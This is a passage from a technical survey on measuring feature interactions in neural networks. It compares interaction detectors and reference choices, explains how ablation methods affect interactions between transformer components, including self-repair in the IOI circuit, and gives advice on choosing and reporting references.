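Neural Interaction Detection (2017) needs no explicit reference. In a fully connected network, two inputs can interact only if a path through the network brings them together, and the method checks for this in the first hidden layer. For each unit there, it multiplies the smaller of the two inputs' absolute weights by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output, calculated from the later weights. It then sums the results over these units. Persistence Interaction Detection (2020) treats the weights of all layers as a graph and measures how strongly the graph's connections join a set of inputs.

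These scores depend on how a network computes its function. Janizek and colleagues point out that two networks can represent the same function with very different first layers. For example,

$$x_1 + x_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, -x_1 - x_2),$$

and the same sum also equals

$$\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, -x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - \max(0, -x_2).$$

In the first network, both hidden units combine the inputs with weights of size 1, so Neural Interaction Detection gives the pair a score of 2. In the second, no unit combines them, so the score is 0. The function is additive in both cases, so the first score is a false positive.

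Weights also do not show whether the data ever reach a kink. If both inputs lie between $-1$ and 1, the unit $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 100)$ is always linear, but it has the same weights as $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. Changing the units of an input rescales its weights and can change the ranking, so avoiding a reference does not remove the dependence on units described earlier. These detectors also score the whole network, so they cannot show how strong an interaction is for a single input. Janizek and colleagues add that Neural Interaction Detection does not apply to networks with convolutions, recurrent units or self-attention.

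### Comparisons on known functions

Janizek and colleagues compared detectors on simulated data with ten independent, normally distributed inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each a function of a different pair of inputs, such as $x_ix_j$ or $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$. They trained a network with three layers of 64 ReLU units, which explained over 99% of the variance, and used each detector to rank the pairs. They then multiplied the top-ranked terms in the outcome by random noise, retrained the network, and recorded how fast its error rose. The error should rise faster when a detector ranks the largest terms first.

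They repeated this for five kinds of terms. Integrated Hessians outperformed Archipelago's detector, Neural Interaction Detection and two other heuristic methods on all five, and did about as well as the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. It was also much faster than the Shapley-based methods. With 500 inputs, even a rough estimate of the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 predictions would have taken about 1,000 hours.

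The benchmark counts each whole term as an interaction, including any main effects it contains. For example, $\tanh(x_i + x_j)$ is almost additive near zero, where it is close to $x_i + x_j$. A detector can lose points for correctly giving this term a low score at those inputs. Neural Interaction Detection was also at a disadvantage because it had to use one ranking for all inputs, while the correct order varied between them.

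In a separate test with products as terms, Janizek and colleagues varied only the reference for their own method, Integrated Hessians. They used the minimum of each feature, a single random point, an average over random points, and an average over the training data. Both averages did better than either single baseline, and the training data did best. This is largely because Integrated Hessians gives a product half of its four-term difference, which is $(x_i - b_i)(x_j - b_j)/2$. Averaged over training data whose features are independent and have means near zero, this is close to $x_ix_j/2$, half the term that the benchmark removes. A single baseline of zeros would give the same result but was not tested. The test therefore favours references centred at zero and does not show that averaging is better in general.

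Tsang and colleagues used functions of 40 variables, with every variable set to 1 in the input and $-1$ in the baseline. $F_1$ is a sum of products and single variables. The other functions replace the products with rules that output 1 if every variable in a set has a required value and $-1$ otherwise. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a pair that interacts ranks above a pair that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. The table omits Integrated Hessians, which has a score only for $F_1$, where it also gets 1.00.

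| Detector | $F_1$: products | $F_2$: two 20-input rules | $F_3$: one rule requires baseline values | $F_4$: one rule mixes both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Two-way ANOVA | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

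Tsang and colleagues chose these functions to suit the two contexts that Archipelago tests, and say the other detectors failed because they were not designed for those contexts. This explanation seems incomplete for the two Shapley-based indices. In $F_2$, the exact Shapley interaction index is $2/19$ for each pair within a single rule and zero for each pair that shares no rule, so an exact calculation would rank the pairs perfectly. An exact calculation of the Shapley-Taylor index would also do so, as would exact calculations of both indices on $F_3$ and $F_4$ if one ranks pairs by absolute value. An AUC near 0.5 therefore most likely results from how the experiment approximated the indices.

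The two benchmarks thus rank Archipelago and the Shapley-based methods in opposite orders. One uses only two-input terms, so contexts hardly matter if the network has learned the function well. The other uses rules with up to 20 inputs, and pairs of inputs in a rule interact in very few contexts.

The method in *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) divides each input's range into bins and fits tables of main effects and pairwise interactions to the network's outputs by least squares. It then shifts the tables so that every row and column of each interaction table sums to zero, and scores each pair of inputs by the root-mean-square of its table's entries. Kim and colleagues report that on simulated and real tabular data it recovered the true interactions more accurately than sampling-based methods from the SHAP family, and that its results were more stable across networks. They recommend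 it for data with a small or moderate number of features and a clear grid-like structure, and consider it less suited to the internal representations of image and text models.

This comparison treats the pairwise term of a functional ANOVA as the true interaction, and ORACLE fits the same kind of term. A Shapley-based index designed to give pairs a share of higher-order terms would score worse even if it were exact. The comparison also has a problem when inputs are correlated, because Kim and colleagues define the true interaction with conditional averages. As shown earlier, these give $x_1 + x_2$ an interaction of $-r(x_1 + x_2)$. With a correlation of 0.5, the "true" strength would be about 0.87, while ORACLE's least-squares fit would correctly give a value close to zero.

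### GRANITE: finding regions where explanations agree

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (*GRANITE*, 2026) try to reduce disagreement between explanations instead of choosing the best one. They compare only explanations with the same purpose, such as two explanations of one prediction or two measures of importance for accuracy. They define disagreement as a difference between such explanations that comes from the reference or from how they handle interactions.

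Interaction detectors can disagree because they handle interactions differently or because they use different references. If two methods use the same reference but handle interactions differently, their scores differ by a weighted sum of higher-order pure interactions. If they handle interactions in the same way but one uses the conditional reference and the other the marginal, the difference depends on how far the two distributions of absent inputs diverge. Both differences disappear when there are no interactions and the inputs are independent.

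GRANITE therefore grows a decision tree to find regions of the input space where interactions or dependencies are weak. At each step, it tries up to 40 cut points per feature, recalculates both explanations using only the data on each side of the cut, and keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement between them. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would have fewer than 20 data points, then removes splits that helped too little.

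In the three-input example, suppose $x_3$ is either 0 or 1 and the data are split on its value. Where $x_3 = 1$, the function is $1 + x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, and the pair $(1,2)$ has an interaction of 2. Where $x_3 = 0$, the interaction is 1. Within each region, the pure interaction, the full interaction and both Shapley-based indices agree, because no three-input term remains to share out. The split shows how the interaction depends on input 3, instead of giving four conflicting scores. Integrated Hessians would still give half of each value.

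Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on hourly bicycle rentals, with ten features describing the time and the weather. The table shows the disagreement that remained for a neural network on held-out data, as a percentage of the disagreement without splits. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight regions.

| Explanations compared | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on predictions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
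| Full and pure effects on accuracy | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Conditional and marginal effects on predictions | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal effects on accuracy | 21% | 9% | 2% |

For a boosted-tree model of the same data, the splits were easy to interpret. One separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

Splitting the input range can produce percentages as low as those in the first row even when a function has no natural regions. For example, the product of two independent inputs, each uniform over some range, varies smoothly, but halving the range of either input reduces the mean squared gap between full and pure effects to a quarter. Three rounds of splits would leave 25%, 6% and 2% of the original gap. Low disagreement alone is therefore no evidence that the network behaves differently in distinct regions. The percentages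 do suggest that a few features cause most of the disagreement. If all 45 pairs of ten such inputs interacted equally, the first split would affect only nine pairs and leave 85% of the gap.

Splitting also changes the reference, since the values that replace absent inputs in each region come only from that region's data. As a region shrinks, its inputs come closer to the values that replace them, and measured interactions tend to shrink too, as they do when a baseline approaches the input. With small enough regions, almost any two methods would agree on a smooth network because there would be little interaction left to measure. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may require many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read. They treat interactions and dependencies separately, and removing both at once could take many splits.

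The results in the table are for single features. GRANITE can also compare scores for pairs, which Herbinger and colleagues demonstrate on a simulated function whose pairwise interactions change when $x_3$ crosses zero. The method found that threshold from 2,000 samples, and no interactions among three or more inputs remained on either side. GRANITE's definition of disagreement applies to methods that use masked outputs, so it does not explain why Integrated Hessians or a weight-based detector gives a different answer. It also does not show which of two explanations is appropriate for the data as a whole.

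### Diagnosing a disagreement

When two detectors disagree on a network, one can match their settings one at a time and see which change makes their scores agree. The first setting to match is the output, since a score for a logit and a score for a probability can have opposite signs. One should also undo any scaling, such as Archipelago's squaring, the denominator of the H-statistic, or the factor of two in Integrated Hessians.

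The next step is to check whether the detectors use the same reference. A quick way is to compare $F_0$, the output with everything masked, which is a single number that many tools can report. If the $F_0$ values differ, the references differ. If they match, one should still compare $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the pair, because the marginal and conditional references have the same $F_0$.

With the reference fixed, one can calculate the pair's four-term difference with all other inputs absent and again with all of them present, using at most eight masked outputs. If the two results differ, higher-order interactions are present, and methods that weight contexts differently will disagree. If they are equal, higher-order interactions may still appear in other contexts, so it helps to try a few random ones. An exact average with positive weights must lie between the smallest and largest differences over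 all contexts. In the three-input example, a score of 0.72 lies below both possible values, so the method does not compute such an average.

The order of these steps affects how much of the gap each one seems to explain. Suppose one analyst uses a baseline of zeros and reports a Shapley-Taylor index of $4/3$ for the three-input example, while another uses a baseline of $-1$ for every input and reports a full interaction of 8.

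| Changed first | Starting score | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Weighting of contexts | 8 | 8/3 | 4/3 |

The baseline appears to cause 90% of the gap between detectors if it is changed first, but only 20% if the weighting is changed first. Both settings matter and their effects are not additive, so it is better to report all four combinations of baseline and weighting than to attribute the gap to one setting.

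Any remaining gap may be sampling error. In the comparison with 20-input rules, if contexts are sampled with the weights of the Shapley interaction index, a pair's four-term difference is 2 in about one context in 19 and 0 in the rest. The standard error is about 0.10 with 20 samples, as large as the index itself, and about 0.03 with 200. Rerunning each method with a different random seed shows whether the gap is larger than this noise. A more decisive test is to fix all but about ten inputs and calculate the indices exactly, which needs only 1,024 network outputs for ten inputs.

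Integrated Hessians has numerical error instead. Its main effects and interactions should add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so a mismatch means the path needs more points. Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were enough in their experiments, and that about 50 were often enough. For a ReLU network, one should also repeat the calculation with a higher $\beta$, because the sum can be correct for the smoothed network even if smoothing has changed the interaction.

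A weight-based detector uses no reference or context that could be matched to those of other methods. If it reports a pair that the other methods miss, one can search for a rectangle of realistic inputs with a nonzero four-term difference. Finding one confirms that the inputs interact, perhaps far from the input and baseline that the other methods used. If a thorough search finds none, the weights probably combine the inputs in a way that cancels out or never affects the output on the data.

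## Does the same problem arise for interactions between parts inside a network?

The same problem arises inside a network. Neurons, attention heads and whole layers can interact just as inputs can, and measuring their interactions takes the same four outputs. To remove an internal part, researchers replace its activation (the number or vector it passes on) with another value. They call this ablation, and the replacement serves as the reference.

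Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks used in current language models. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (a small fully connected network). Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input.

If 1 and 2 are two parts of an otherwise intact network, the four-term difference compares the damage from removing each part alone with the damage from removing both:

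$$F_{12} - F_1 - F_2 + F_0 = (F_{12} - F_2) + (F_{12} - F_1) - (F_{12} - F_0).$$

The interaction between two parts is negative when removing both does more damage than the total from removing each one separately. This is a full interaction because all other parts stay in place.

Replacing one input leaves the values of the other inputs unchanged, but ablating a head inside the network can change the outputs of later heads that it feeds into, even though their weights stay the same.

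### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

| Ablation | Replacement | Matching reference for inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Baseline of zeros |
| Mean | The activation's average over a set of inputs | Mean baseline |
| Resample | The activation on another, randomly chosen input | Marginal if all removed parts use the same other input, product if each uses its own |
| Optimal | The constant that harms performance least | A learned baseline |

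In language tasks, the other input is often a copy of the prompt with only the relevant detail changed, such as the names. Because the rest of the prompt stays the same, this input is closer to a conditional reference.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed the last method in the table. They replace an activation with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x; a), f(x))\big],$$

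where $f(x; a)$ is the network's output with the activation set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far this is from the original output. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Every constant deletes the same information, so the least harmful constant involves the least spoofing. Random replacements that ignore the current input can't do better than the best constant, because their expected harm is an average over constants.

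This reasoning applies to the damage from one removal. An interaction is a difference between damages, so minimizing each one could make the interaction larger or smaller. The best constants also depend on which other parts are missing, so $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_0$ may each use different ones.

### Two heads with the same signal

Suppose two heads each output 1 for a positive sentence and $-1$ for a negative one. A later unit adds the two outputs, then raises any sum below 0 to 0 and lowers any sum above 1 to 1. The table shows the interaction for a positive sentence.

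| Replacement for each removed head | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ and $F_2$ | $F_0$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero, or mean if 50% of sentences are positive) | 1 | 1 | 0 | $-1$ |
| 0.5 (mean if 75% are positive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $-0.5$ (mean if 25% are positive) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $-1$ (value from a negative sentence) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a replacement of $0$, either head is enough, so they look redundant. With $-0.5$, removing one head halves the output and removing both reduces it to zero, so they look independent. With $-1$, both heads seem necessary. With $0.5$, both look irrelevant because two average values add up to 1. The three mean ablations differ only in the sentences used to calculate the mean.

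Resample ablation gives another result. If half the sentences are positive and both heads take their values from the same other sentence, the interaction is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so it averages 0.5. Mean ablation with the same data gives $-1$.

For optimal ablation, suppose $L$ is the squared error and half the sentences are positive. Replacing one head with any constant between 0 and 1 never changes the output. With both heads replaced, the unit's output can't depend on the sentence, and the constant output that minimizes the error is 0.5. The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$. The heads therefore count as redundant under optimal ablation, which seems right for two copies of the same information.

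### Evidence from circuits

The most studied example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Researchers score the model by the difference between the logits of the two names. They have also identified a circuit for IOI, a subset of the network's parts that supposedly performs the task. To test a circuit, they ablate everything else and calculate the percentage of the logit difference that remains, known as the circuit's faithfulness.

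The IOI circuit originally scored 87% with mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, retested it with other methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and much higher when they ablated the connections between parts instead of each part's whole output. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean.

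A second circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the whole model left about 33% of answers correct, the same as guessing. Resample ablation left 0% correct, because the replacement activations always came from an athlete in a different sport. The two methods therefore give different values of $F_0$, and this difference would affect every interaction measured against the fully ablated model.

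Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and resample ablation preserves it, so the connection belongs to the correct circuit only under zero ablation. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined unless the ablation method is also specified.

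The measured effect of removing a single part is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. Li and Janson measured the damage from removing each of the 156 heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median part, optimal ablation caused 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. By their argument, most of the damage measured with the older methods comes from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later parts of the network. An interaction is calculated from three such measurements (removing one part, the other, and both), and it is unclear how much of the spoofing effect cancels out.

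The same problem appears in more recent work on larger models. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared heads linked to reasoning with heads from the base model. In preliminary tests with mean ablation, removing either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. The study therefore used zero ablation, and treats its results only as evidence about complete removal. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for circuits in models adapted to low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

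Even "zero" can be ambiguous. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of zeroing a single head in GPT-2 small. One sets the head's own output to zero. The other zeroes part of the layer's output after the layer has mixed all its heads together. The second is a natural way to write the code, but it is a programming error because it doesn't isolate one head. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the methods shared none of their five most important heads.

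### Studies that remove two parts at once

The results so far concern single parts, groups of parts or whole circuits. Some recent studies measure pairs of parts, but none appears to have compared the same pairs' interactions under zero, mean and resample ablation. We therefore don't know how much the choice of ablation changes interactions in a real network.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) used mean ablation on all 45 pairs of ten attention heads involved in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, and scored each pair separately for synergy and redundancy. Synergy was strongest between heads that continue repeated patterns and heads that suppress the wrong name (0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003). Three heads had almost no effect alone but contributed substantially in pairs.

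*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used zero ablation on all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies particle jets. For one pair, the damage from removing each head separately summed to 2.244, but removing both together caused damage of only 0.732. The study calls this shortfall redundancy. In this report's terms, however, the four-term difference is $+1.512$, and a positive value indicates complements. Two heads that can replace each other give a negative value. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which removed heads and MLP neurons from medical language models, also calls a shortfall redundancy. Its one clear result is a joint effect about 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects, based on a single unreplicated measurement.

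The jet result is also odd because removing both heads did less harm than removing one of them alone. The two separate damages add up to 2.244, so at least one of them is 1.122 or more, which exceeds the damage from removing both. Overlap between the heads can't explain this, because removing a second useful head should not undo harm from removing the first. One possible explanation is that zeroing only one head leaves the network with an unusual combination of activations. Repeating the measurement with mean or resample ablation would help check this.

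The scale used to measure the output can also create an interaction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, identifies three heads as interchangeable backups by comparing their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects. It measures these effects by KL divergence, which reflects how much two probability distributions differ and, for small changes, grows roughly with the square of the change. If two heads shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both produces about four times the divergence of removing one. That is about twice the sum of the separate effects, even if the heads' effects on the logits are additive.

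### Self-repair as a negative interaction

When researchers ablate a part, later parts sometimes change their outputs and make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it by comparing the actual change in the correct token's logit with the change expected from the removed attention head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

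At least two mechanisms can produce it. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early part adds 1 to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, so removing the early part also stops the subtraction. Alternatively, the later part could be a backup that does nothing until the early part is removed and then adds 0.7. The table gives the logit in each case with zero ablation, with the early part as input 1 and the later part as input 2.

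| Later part | $F_{12}$ | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | $F_0$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.7 in response | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $-0.7$ |
| Adds 0.7 as a backup | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | $-0.7$ |

Self-repair is 0.7 in both cases, and the four-term difference is its negative, −0.7. So you can't tell from the interaction alone whether a part is a backup or was already opposing the signal.

The IOI task seems to involve both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads that mainly copy the correct name lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. But *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to two heads that normally suppress the name being copied and suppress it less once the copying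 heads are removed.

Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring how much a head's effect grows after the three copying heads are removed. They prove that this change is the sum of all the head's interactions with the removed heads. With three removed heads, the sum has three pairwise terms, three third-order terms and one fourth-order term, so it can be used to identify a backup head but not which of the three heads it backs up. Ranking heads by this growth separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network.

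The closest thing to a pairwise interaction measured at several replacement values comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the verdict. They then moved these core neurons step by step from their value on one statement ($\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to their value on the other ($\lambda = -1$). At each step, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. Over this range, the contribution followed a nearly straight line,

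$$E(\lambda) = c + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants for that unit.

The four-term difference between the core and the later unit is the unit's contribution in the intact model minus its contribution after the change:

$$E(1) - E(\lambda) = \gamma(1 - \lambda).$$

The interaction therefore doubles as the replacement moves from the midpoint to the opposite value. Zero and mean ablation correspond to different values of $\lambda$ for different prompts, so under either method the interaction between the same two parts would vary in size. The match with a fixed reference is inexact because Ahmad and colleagues also recalculate the later unit's replacement at each step.

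Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, indicating a negative interaction. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate steps left out of the fit, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The units came from a list chosen for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for a typical unit.

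### Is self-repair a response to unusual activations?

Self-repair might be a side effect of disturbing the network. Li and Janson point out that one can usually predict a neuron's value almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so almost any replacement inside a network is off-manifold. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The training process therefore did not directly train the model to compensate for missing parts.

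Rushing and Nanda identified one such side effect. Before calculating the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, which makes the divisor smaller and scales up everything that is left. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it makes the divisor about 2% smaller. The logit becomes $9.5 \times 1.02 = 9.69$, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or neuron has changed its output.

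For one head in a small model, on the tokens where the head mattered most, removing it shrank the normalisation divisor in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, they estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a removed head's direct effect, but they describe this figure as a rough indication, and it depends on capping extreme values.

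Other evidence suggests that much of self-repair reflects how the intact network works. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the core neurons within their natural range of activations, the later units responded in proportion, whereas a reaction to a broken network would more likely appear suddenly beyond some point. The response levelled off when they pushed the core neurons beyond this range. In all four models, how steeply a unit responded correlated with how well its weights aligned with those of the core neurons (0.55 to 0.82). They conclude that these units already oppose the core in the intact model, and that ablation only releases this opposition. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures come from different tasks and measures, and single neurons probably change the size of the residual stream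 less than whole heads do.

Gong and colleagues tested whether any equally severe disturbance would activate the IOI backup heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the copying heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets identified the backups with an AUC of only 0.40, slightly worse than chance, so the response depends on which heads are removed. This does not completely rule out a side effect of ablation, since removing the copying heads could create unusual activations specifically for the heads that read their output. But Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text without any ablation, so at least that behaviour is not a product of ablation.

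## How should a reference be chosen, tested and reported?

No reference suits every purpose, so the choice should start from the question. The table pairs four common questions with a reference or decomposition and gives the main limitation of each.

| Question | Reference or decomposition | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output rather than that one? | A baseline equal to the comparison input | Interactions of inputs that have the same value in both cases |
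| How does the output respond when someone sets the inputs? | Marginal | Whether the resulting combinations can occur, or what would happen if changing one quantity in the world changed another |
| What do the inputs jointly tell us about the output? | Conditional | Whether the network uses both inputs, or combines them non-additively |
| How much of the function is non-additive on the data, apart from correlation? | Hierarchically orthogonal (generalized functional ANOVA) | How the network responds when correlated inputs diverge |

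Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with an income of 20,000 and debts of 90,000, and approves another of the same age with an income of 50,000 and debts of 10,000. With the approved applicant as the baseline, the four-term difference for income and debt shows whether the effect of changing income between the two applicants' values depends on which applicant's debt is used. Every interaction with age is zero because the applicants are the same age, even if the network relies heavily on age. Using another approved applicant as the baseline may give a different interaction because it makes a different comparison.

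In their guide for practitioners, Fumagalli and colleagues treat the reference as one of four choices. The others are whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to report single features, groups or interactions, and how much of the higher-order terms to include. They classify references by how far the explanation should reflect the data distribution: not at all (baseline), partly (marginal) or fully (conditional). This is useful, but to choose among the three, an analyst still needs to know what question the explanation should answer.

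Sarpong and Commey give more specific defaults. For tabular data, they recommend using the marginal reference, and also discussing the conditional reference when a correlation is structural, such as when one column is a function of another. For images, they consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong and prefer a blurred or mean image. Their advice on images seems too general, because zeros did better than both blurred and mean images on CIFAR-10 in the masking test by Ren and colleagues.

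### What each reference costs

Each masked input needs one call to the network with a baseline, or one call per background row with a marginal reference. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the number of masked inputs depends on the score. A pure or full interaction of $s$ features needs $2^s$, while an exact Shapley-based index needs all $2^d$. The table gives approximate totals for one prediction by a network with ten inputs.

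| Score | Masked inputs | Calls with a baseline | Calls with 100 background rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure interaction of one pair | 4 | 4 | 400 |
| Pure interactions of all 45 pairs | 56 | 56 | 5,600 |
| Exact Shapley interaction index | 1,024 | 1,024 | 102,000 |

It helps to use the same background rows for all four terms of a pairwise interaction. Each row then gives its own interaction value, and the spread of these values gives the standard error.

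A conditional reference also requires a model of how the absent inputs depend on the present ones. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared many such models. To explain 250 predictions with eight features, the methods that sample absent values made up to 15,875,000 calls to the model being explained. These calls took about 3 seconds of processor time for a linear model and 35 minutes for a more complicated additive model with interactions. Methods that predict the masked output directly avoid most of these calls but can take much longer to train. In the same experiment, their total time ranged from half a second for linear regressions to almost 14 hours for a neural network.

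Olsen and colleagues found that methods that assume a particular data distribution are usually the most accurate when the assumption is nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Ignoring the dependence between features became relatively more accurate with only 100 training rows, because that was too little data to learn the dependence well.

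The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues used the same criterion as Frye and colleagues, which is the mean squared error when predicting the model's full output from partial inputs. The last column shows Olsen and colleagues' version of the neural surrogate that Frye and colleagues proposed.

| Data | Features | Marginal reference | Best conditional estimate | Neural surrogate |
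|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 7 | 8.68 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.154 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.085 |

On the wine and census data, the marginal reference was closer to the true conditional reference than the surrogate was. A poorly fitted conditional model can therefore be worse than the marginal reference, even for answering a conditional question. The best estimate for the census data took about 35 days of processor time, compared with 70 minutes for the marginal reference.

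The criterion can rank the methods, but its lowest possible value is unknown, so it cannot show how close the best one is to the truth. It does give a lower limit on the error of the others. For abalone, where the model predicts an animal's age, the marginal reference scores 7.5 higher than the best estimate. The root-mean-square difference between its masked outputs and the true conditional ones is therefore at least $\sqrt{7.5}$, or about 2.7 years. All of these experiments concerned single-feature explanations, and none of the explained models in the table was a neural network. However, errors in masked outputs carry over to the interactions computed from them.

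### A sensitivity check

Even a precise question usually leaves several defensible references to choose from. A bank that asks how its network responds to changes in an applicant's data could use the mean applicant, the median applicant, rows from all applicants or rows from approved applicants. Calculating the interactions with each reference shows which findings depend on that choice. The scores below are invented.

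| Pair (invented scores) | Mean baseline | Median baseline | Marginal, all applicants | Marginal, approved applicants | Range | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.34 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Age and years in job | 0.12 | 0.05 | $-0.08$ | $-0.15$ | $-0.15$ to 0.12 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Savings and loan size | $-0.10$ | $-0.12$ | $-0.11$ | $-0.09$ | $-0.12$ to $-0.09$ | 3, 2, 2, 3 |

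The ranks use absolute values. Income and debt have a positive interaction that ranks first under every reference, so the bank can report its sign and rank, although its size varies by about half. Savings and loan size have a stable negative interaction. For age and years in job, the sign depends on the reference, and the bank should say so instead of reporting one value. The average of the four scores is about $-0.02$, which would wrongly suggest that the pair hardly interacts under any reference. The bank also can't say which of the last two pairs is stronger.

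The check should include only references used to answer the same question. If a conditional reference gave income and debt a score of $-0.10$, that would not invalidate the positive scores, because the conditional score also reflects the statistical dependence between income and debt. The bank should report the conditional score separately.

Sampling noise can look like sensitivity to the reference. Sarpong and Commey suggest comparing each result with a run that uses more computation before concluding that the references disagree. The analyst should also choose the references before seeing the scores, because it is easy to find reasons to drop a reference that gives an interaction an unwelcome sign. Unlike a confidence interval, the range of scores across references has no stated probability of containing a true value, and adding references can never narrow it.

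### Planted interactions and additive controls

A score can be stable under every reference and still reflect an interaction the network learned by mistake. To check for this, researchers can train networks on outcomes generated by a known function. If the function is additive, any interaction the procedure attributes to it is false. If the function contains an interaction, the procedure should find it.

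Both tests are more informative when they use the real input rows, because artificial inputs rarely have the same correlations. The additive control can use Friedman and Popescu's procedure, described earlier, which keeps the rows and replaces the outcomes with an additive model's predictions plus shuffled errors. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* instead draws new labels from the additive model's predicted probabilities. To plant an interaction, one adds a term of known size, such as $0.5x_1x_2$, to the additive predictions before training.

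It also helps to apply the same reference to the known function. If an additive function gets a nonzero interaction score, the reference causes it, as when the conditional reference gives $x_1 + x_2$ an interaction. If only the trained network gets a nonzero score, the score comes from errors in what the network learned, including its behaviour away from the data. For a planted interaction, the correct size depends on the reference, so the known function's score under that reference is the right target for the network's score.

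The number of control networks limits how strong the evidence can be. With 19 additive controls, a pair's real score would exceed all of its control scores by chance about once in 20 times. Among 45 pairs, a few would probably do so. A stricter test compares each real score with the largest score of any pair in each control network.

Friedman and Popescu compared each score with its mean and standard deviation in the controls. In their test on artificial data, the method also recovered the order of the two planted interactions, one among three inputs and one between two. They then applied it to real data on house values in 506 Boston neighbourhoods. They found that the number of rooms interacted with air pollution and with the pupil-teacher ratio, but found no three-way interactions involving rooms. Nobody knows the true function for these data, so this application cannot show how often the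 method is wrong.

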